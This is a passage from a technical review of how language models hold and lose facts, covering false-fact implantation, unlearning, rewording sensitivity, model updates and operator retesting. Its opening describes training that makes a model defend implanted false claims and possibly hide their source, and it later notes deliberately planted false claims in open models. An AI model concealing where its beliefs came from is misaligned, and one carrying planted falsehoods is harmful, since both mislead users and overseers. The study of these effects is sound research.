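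Beliefs acquired this way were also weaker when challenged. The user asked whether the claim was accurate, objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and then asked the model to correct itself. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning that penalized any mention of the prompt raised this to 55%. Models trained on documents about one fact resisted these challenges better. The reinforcement learning may also have taught the model to hide its source without changing how it treated the claim.

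Sutradhar and Roger looked for signs of hidden disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates hidden states in the middle layers into words. They counted how many of the ten most prominent words were ones such as "false" and "wrong". At the end of the tagged text, the original model averaged 0.534 such words for false claims and 0.007 for true ones. In the trained model, the averages were 0.013 and 0.010, so the difference had almost disappeared.

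However, training also weakened this signal for false statements outside the tags, from 1.74 words to about 0.3, so the lens may show that the model had become worse at flagging falsehoods in its system prompt in general. Before reinforcement learning, the lens readings also didn't predict which facts the model would defend.

Strictly speaking, a fact between the tags isn't parametric knowledge, because the model reads it from the prompt. Training changes the weights so that the model treats tagged text as established. How firmly a model keeps to a claim therefore depends partly on how it was trained to treat the source.

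### A side effect of implanted facts

Implanting a single false fact can make a model more likely to accept other inventions. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented things such as the mineral "orrenite". The score was the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938 on invented things, while 25 models, each trained on documents about one false fact, averaged 0.620. The model trained on tagged facts scored 0.842.

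Training models on one fact, with 10,000 documents each, raised the average probability they gave to invented things being real from 0.8% to 34.3%. It did not make them less likely to rate real things as real. Also training on an equal amount of ordinary web text, as Slocum and colleagues did, might reduce the damage.

### Removing a fact from one kind of question

Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as private or dangerous information, from a model. In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) tested whether unlearning a fact with one kind of question also removes it from answers to other kinds. (They are a different team from the Ye and colleagues who studied fine-tuning.) They tried to remove facts about 200 well-known people, including the author Stephen King.

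They compared four common methods. Rejection tuning trains the model to answer questions about the person with "I don't know" or a similar refusal. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also encourages refusals and pushes the model away from its original answers. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make passages about the person less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also makes these passages less probable but is more stable.

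The researchers then measured the probability that the model gave the right answer when they posed the question in four forms: direct, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, and one that the model must answer character by character. The last two require tokens that unlearning had not specifically suppressed. The table shows the average probabilities, in percent, for Llama 3 8B. The researchers developed the method in the last row.

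| Method | Direct question | Fill in the blank | Multiple choice | Character by character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 46.1 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Rejection tuning | 19.3 | 51.1 | 67.4 | 34.3 |
| DPO | 23.5 | 56.3 | 68.3 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 26.5 | 39.5 | 57.2 | 36.3 |
| NPO | 24.5 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 35.1 |
| Concept redirection | 13.1 | 31.3 | 54.0 | 30.3 |

Rejection tuning lowered the probability of the right answer by 58% for direct questions but by only 6% for multiple choice. Ye and colleagues conclude that this refusal training is tied to the format of its examples. Gradient ascent and NPO worked better on fill-in-the-blank questions than on multiple choice. They attribute this to the methods suppressing particular tokens rather than the knowledge behind them. For instance, a method can make "1947" less probable without changing the probability of the letter of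 the option that contains it.

The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because guessing would still produce some correct answers after complete forgetting. If the questions had four options, the probability of a correct guess would be about 25%. On that assumption, gradient ascent removed 31% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 20% of the raw probability. The corrected figure for rejection tuning is still only 9%.

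Some of the apparent forgetting was not specific to the targets, since the models also did worse on other people. Rejection tuning lowered the probability of right answers to direct questions about people the model was supposed to remember by 48%, because the model had partly learned to refuse questions in general. When answers were given character by character, NPO lowered their probability in Mistral 7B by 80% for the targets and by 72% for everyone else.

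Researchers had already questioned how unlearning is measured. According to Ye and colleagues, Thaker et al. (2024) argued that existing benchmarks were weak measures of progress because methods could overfit to them, and called for more varied questions. Lynch et al. (2024) had also found that an unlearning method performed poorly on multiple-choice questions.

### Redirecting a name

Concept redirection edits one feed-forward matrix so that the name "Stephen King" produces a hidden state close to that of another person, such as Donald Trump. The method resembles ROME but adds AlphaEdit's projection to protect other facts. In Llama 3 8B, it outperformed the other methods on every form of question and lowered the probability of correct answers about other people by at most 8%.

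The edited model placed King's childhood in Queens and described him as "later known as Donald Trump". The edit hides the facts about King without needing to remove them, because it changes what the model associates with his name. The model still gave the correct multiple-choice option an average probability of 54%. Later training can also bring back facts that unlearning seemed to have removed.

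### Easy to hide, hard to erase

A model can fail to recall a fact when a question is reworded, yet keep that fact through training designed to remove it, because hiding a fact takes much less than erasing it. One failed step in recall or a slightly stronger rival answer is enough to hide it. Erasing it requires changing every part of the network that could still produce it, including in response to questions nobody has thought to test. The usual tests add to the contrast, because a fact can count as fragile after one wrong answer and as encoded after one right answer.

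Access failure explains much of this evidence. The model trained on false claims about gravity could still identify the error, and models often still chose the right option after unlearning. But access failure doesn't explain every case. A model trained to refuse may retrieve the answer but not output it, and Qwen retrieved the usual baking temperature but did not use it.

Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on documents written only in English gave the implanted answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This fits poorly with the idea that models store facts strictly as the wording they were trained on. It remains plausible that storage depends partly on wording, because a model trained on paraphrases of one description had more trouble applying the fact than one trained on varied documents.

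Models may keep separate copies of a fact for different kinds of question, which would explain the uneven results of unlearning. A single shared copy could also produce these results, since choosing an option takes less knowledge than producing an answer. Training on documents, however, changed answers to open and multiple-choice questions by similar amounts, either because these questions draw on something in common or because varied documents change all the copies at once.

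Interference can explain why methods aimed at one fact or person affect others, as when a model taught one falsehood accepts invented minerals as real. It explains why the original fact survives only in the sense that many related facts support a basic one.

Much of the fragility of edited facts must come from the editing method. In the same model, a false fact inserted with AlphaEdit often failed when a task used it indirectly, while the same fact learned from varied documents usually withstood both indirect use and argument. Weights can therefore hold a new fact firmly, at least until further training.

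## Deployed systems and what operators can do

A company that builds on a commercial model usually can't inspect its weights, and may not be told when they change. It can only send the model questions and compare the answers. Researchers who study commercial models mostly work under the same limits, so they can measure how often answers change but can rarely say why.

### Rewording questions to commercial models

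*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, four of them from OpenAI, on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 mini reworded each question in several ways, and the researchers discarded any rewording that a language model or a separate classifier judged to be a different question. The table shows the percentage of questions the larger OpenAI models answered correctly.

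| Model and questions | Original wording | Average over all wordings | Correct in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 |

On SimpleQA, rewording the questions lowered GPT-4.1's average accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the model failed at least one rewording of about a third of the questions it had first answered correctly. The average changed little because losses and gains nearly cancelled out. When each question is scored by its most common result across the wordings, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had first answered correctly and gained 7.2% of the others. Each change affected a little over 4% of all the questions.

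When rewording a question makes a model lose the correct answer, the model may decline to answer rather than give a false one. GPT-4o declined to answer 55.8% of the original SimpleQA questions and 63.6% of the rewordings, and it also gave fewer wrong answers after rewording. Human checkers agreed that the two questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of pairs, so some rewordings may have changed the meaning slightly. Even a few faulty rewordings can noticeably lower the share of questions answered correctly in every wording, but stricter checks didn't change the conclusions.

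### Medicine and law

*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered questions about medical treatments when given summaries of clinical trials. Each of the 6,614 pairs contained a positive and a negative version of a question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model judged whether the two answers drew the same conclusion from the trials.

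Answers to oppositely framed questions agreed in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the positive question was asked twice. Most of the disagreement would therefore have occurred without rewording, and the opposite framing added about four percentage points of disagreement. The difference grew to almost eight points in four-turn conversations where the user kept pressing one view. Using plain language instead of medical terms made no significant difference.

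The models had the same trial summaries each time, so these results concern how they interpret evidence rather than how they recall stored facts. Supplying documents evidently doesn't remove sensitivity to wording.

Tests that reword legal questions also need to repeat the original wording, because otherwise variation between identical runs may be mistaken for an effect of the rewording. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 disputes to three models 20 times each, with identical wording and settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named different winners across the 20 runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The cases were hard, since the judges had disagreed about them, and one different answer in 20 was enough to count a question as unstable.

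*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested the effect of rewording by giving 15 mostly older models 138 scenarios about the ordinary meaning of legal language, each in nine variants. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both possible judgments at least once. However, GPT-4 gave the same judgment in seven or eight of the nine variants for 120 of the 138 scenarios. One or two unusual variants may cause much of the inconsistency, and an operator could find and avoid those.

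Newer models look steadier when users repeat a question. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 prompts ten times each, without rewording them. GPT 5.5 gave consistent answers to 97.0% of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 to 94.4% and Claude 4.7 to 92.2%.

Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, also report high consistency under different instructions. They asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, first plainly and then with five instructions on how to reason, 30 times in each form. The average similarity of the answers was 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

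But their measure compares the general meaning of whole texts, so two long answers about bird flu will score as similar even if one says a food is safe and the other says it isn't. Yun and colleagues also tried a measure of this kind, and it hardly distinguished opposite framings from repeated questions, although opposite framings produced different conclusions more often. In the bird flu study, GPT-5's answers scored as more similar across the five instructions than across exact repetitions, probably because the researchers averaged 30 answers for each instruction before comparing them, which removes much of the random variation.

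### When the model behind a service changes

A provider can replace a model without changing the name of the product. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* compared chatbots' answers to 12 clinical scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven scenarios, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. Some new answers were closer to medical guidelines and others were further away. New model versions and newer guideline content probably explain part of the change, but ordinary variation between two attempts might also contribute.

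Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study answers that were right before an update and wrong after it, which researchers call negative flips. The negative flip rate is

NFR = P(new answer wrong | old answer right)

A new version can have a high rate and still be more accurate overall, because it may also correct many old errors. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. They picked this example afterward to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such flips are.

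The prompt affects how many correct answers are lost when a model is updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models on judging whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28.0% of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right. Between two versions of Gemini Flash, the loss was 4.8% with that prompt and 11.5% with another. The study tested judgments rather than recall of facts, but the result suggests that a prompt tuned to one version needs testing again on the next.

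Compressing a model can also change its answers. One method, quantization, saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) measured how quantization affects factual recall in Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy stayed close to the original at 8 bits per weight but fell in all three models at 4 bits, with a larger drop in the smaller Qwen model than in the larger one.

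The losses were worst for kinds of fact that the original model had not fully learned. Wang and colleagues consider the overall loss modest, and compression occasionally improved recall. But net accuracy can't show how many individual answers changed, so an operator who plans to serve a 4-bit model should test that version, not the full-precision one.

### What tests from outside can show

Closed-book tests come closest to directly measuring how many facts a deployed model can recall. SimpleQA Verified, for instance, asks 1,000 short factual questions and doesn't let the model use tools. According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continued training that uses the test, the test's score balances attempting every question against answering only when confident. This balance matters when comparing models. In results from Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 got nearly twice as many SimpleQA questions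 right as GPT-4o, but the two models were right about equally often when they attempted an answer (43% and 45%).

Published scores go out of date quickly. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first among the commercial models of September 2025, and several newer generations of models have come out since. GPT-5.5's 62.0% in Jeripity Venkata's study is more recent, but it comes from PopQA, so it can't be compared with SimpleQA scores.

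Neither result shows how rewording affects accuracy. *SimpleQA Verified* removed redundant questions from the original set, which suits a test of how many different facts a model recalls but leaves no second wording to compare. Such scores also don't estimate how often a model is right in daily use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, started from questions that interest many users and then kept the ones that were difficult for models.

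Closed-book testing also assumes that the tester knows what the system is doing. With a public chatbot, a changed answer could come from new weights, new hidden instructions or a web search the user doesn't see. Without the training data, nobody can tell whether a model ever saw a fact or in how many wordings. It is also uncertain why answers vary between identical requests. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention rounding differences between servers as one possibility, but they couldn't check because the models are closed.

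These studies therefore can't show whether a model has stored a fact but failed to retrieve it, or has stored it only in a form tied to certain wordings. A correct answer to one rewording is good evidence that the fact is encoded, if the answer is hard to guess and the system isn't searching for it. Failure on every wording tried is much weaker evidence that the fact is missing.

### Supplying facts or storing them

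For most operators, retrieval is the better way to provide facts that must be right. *SimpleQA Verified* reports nearly perfect results once models could use tools. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, supplying a new fact as text worked about twice as well as the best weight edit and left answers to unrelated questions unchanged. An operator can also correct a document without retraining the model.

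The main drawback is that the model will usually repeat a document's errors too. Yun and colleagues gave their models the same trial summaries for both versions of a question, but a real search may find different documents when the question is reworded. The operator needs to test both the search and the model with reworded questions.

Storing facts in the weights makes more sense when the model has to use them without being asked about them directly. Models trained on varied synthetic documents could use facts this way, but Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents for each fact. Such training can also have side effects on other knowledge, and it would be an expensive way to update information such as a price list.

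### Allowing thinking

Thinking helps models recall facts, but how much depends on the model and the questions. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the 32-billion-weight model answered 69.8% of TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording, compared with 44.1% with thinking off.

On SimpleQA, the same model got about 4% of the original questions right with or without thinking. It gave fewer wrong answers with thinking (50.1% instead of 67.8%) and declined more often. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, thinking raised wrong answers from 36.5% to 77.8%, while correct ones stayed at 1.1%. The researchers scored fewer questions with thinking than without it, so small differences mean little, but this rise in wrong answers is too large to dismiss. Thinking can't recover facts that a small model never stored, and it may make the model more willing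 to guess.

An operator should therefore count wrong answers and refusals separately when deciding whether thinking is worth the extra time and computation.

### Comparing answers to several wordings

Asking a question in several wordings and taking the most common answer did little to improve accuracy in this study. With this method, GPT-4.1 answered 38.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38.3% using the original wording. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 19.8% to 16.3%.

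Disagreement between answers to different wordings may be more useful as a warning. The figures from Faghih and colleagues imply that if GPT-4.1 had answered only when all wordings led to the same result, it would have kept about 70% of the TruthfulQA questions and got 84% of those right, up from 76%. On SimpleQA it would have kept 61% of the questions, and its accuracy would have risen only from 38% to 41%. An operator who compared the actual answers might do better. The researchers recorded only whether each answer was correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers counted as agreement.

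Checking whether a model gives the same answer to different wordings of a question can't reveal an error that it makes every time. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that small models answering medical questions sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all five prompt styles. Checking five wordings also takes about five times as many requests, so it suits questions where a mistake would be serious.

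Faghih and colleagues tried a version that needs less compute, in which the model reworded the question and then gave one answer. This raised the number of correct answers in six of seven models, but some of them also gave many more wrong answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. For GPT-4.1, correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points and wrong ones by only 0.2.

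### An acceptance test for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage facts that appear nowhere in the new training data, so an operator needs to retest old facts before releasing each new version. For example, a company could choose 200 facts that its model should know, write five wordings of a question about each, and ask all 1,000 questions before and after fine-tuning.

| Wordings answered correctly | Facts before | Facts after |
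|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 172 | 140 |
| 4 of 5 | 6 | 40 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0 of 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Correct answers out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

Average accuracy is 90% both before and after fine-tuning, but the share of facts that the model gets right in all five wordings falls from 86% to 70%. Before fine-tuning, most of the errors concerned 14 facts that the model always got wrong. Afterward, it gets most of those right in some wordings, but it is now unreliable on many facts that it used to answer correctly in every wording.

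The average leaves a wide range of possibilities. If a is the average accuracy over five wordings and s is the share of facts answered correctly in all five, then

1 − 5(1 − a) ≤ s ≤ a

as long as the left side isn't negative. With a at 90%, s can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the model gets 20 facts wrong in every wording, and 50% if it gets 100 facts wrong in one wording each.

The company should also compare each fact's earlier and later results. Suppose 40 of the 172 fully reliable facts no longer are and 8 others have become so, for a new total of 140. Then 23% of the facts that were fully reliable have stopped being so, although the fully reliable share of all facts fell by only 16 points. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 40 to 8 would almost never happen by chance.

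The company can run the whole test twice on the old model to see how much of this is ordinary variation. If 10 reliable facts fail on the second run even though the weights haven't changed, losing 12 after fine-tuning is not a concern, but losing 40 is. The company should set a limit on acceptable losses before seeing the fine-tuned model's results, and may want a stricter one for facts where an error could harm someone.

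A test that covers only famous facts would miss much of the damage, because fine-tuning mostly harms facts that a model knows less securely. The interference experiments suggest including subjects whose names resemble those in the new training data. The company should also keep some test questions out of any data it uses to repair the model, or the repair may work only for the questions in the test.

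One run costs little because it takes only 1,000 short requests, and the company can reuse the questions when a provider updates its model. If the new version fails, Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky questions back to the old one, which works only while the old version is still available. They found that the new model's confidence best predicted which multiple-choice answers had become wrong, but no single signal worked best for every task and update.

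### Testing an edit

A test of an edit needs more kinds of question, because an edit can work in its original wording and fail almost everywhere else. The table shows what a test might include for an edit that changes the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model.

| Question | Answer wanted | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Where would a tourist go to see the Space Needle? | Paris | The edit works only in its original wording |
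| Is the Space Needle in Seattle, Paris or Rome? | Paris | The edit works only for open questions |
| Which currency do people use near the Space Needle? | The euro | The model doesn't apply the new fact |
| When did the Space Needle open? | 1962, as before | The edit has damaged other facts about the tower |
| Where is Pike Place Market? | Seattle, as before | The edit has spread to similar subjects |

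The tester should let the model write complete answers, and should also test its general abilities, because Anand found that these can collapse even when an edit succeeds.

Writing questions about a fact's consequences takes time, and someone has to decide how far those consequences extend. For a single correction, this may take more work than adding the fact to a document, so retrieval is often more practical even when an edit would work.

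Operators can't reliably predict whether an edit will survive later fine-tuning. A company that corrects a fact by editing should therefore either retest the edit after every later round of training and after compression, or wait to make it until all other training is finished.

The same uncertainty affects a company that builds on someone else's open model. If an earlier developer inserted a false claim, by mistake or on purpose, fine-tuning for a new task may leave that claim in place. Ordinary retesting won't find it unless the altered fact is on the test list. The company can check a claim it suspects by asking about it in several ways, but correct answers on 200 facts are little evidence that the rest are intact.
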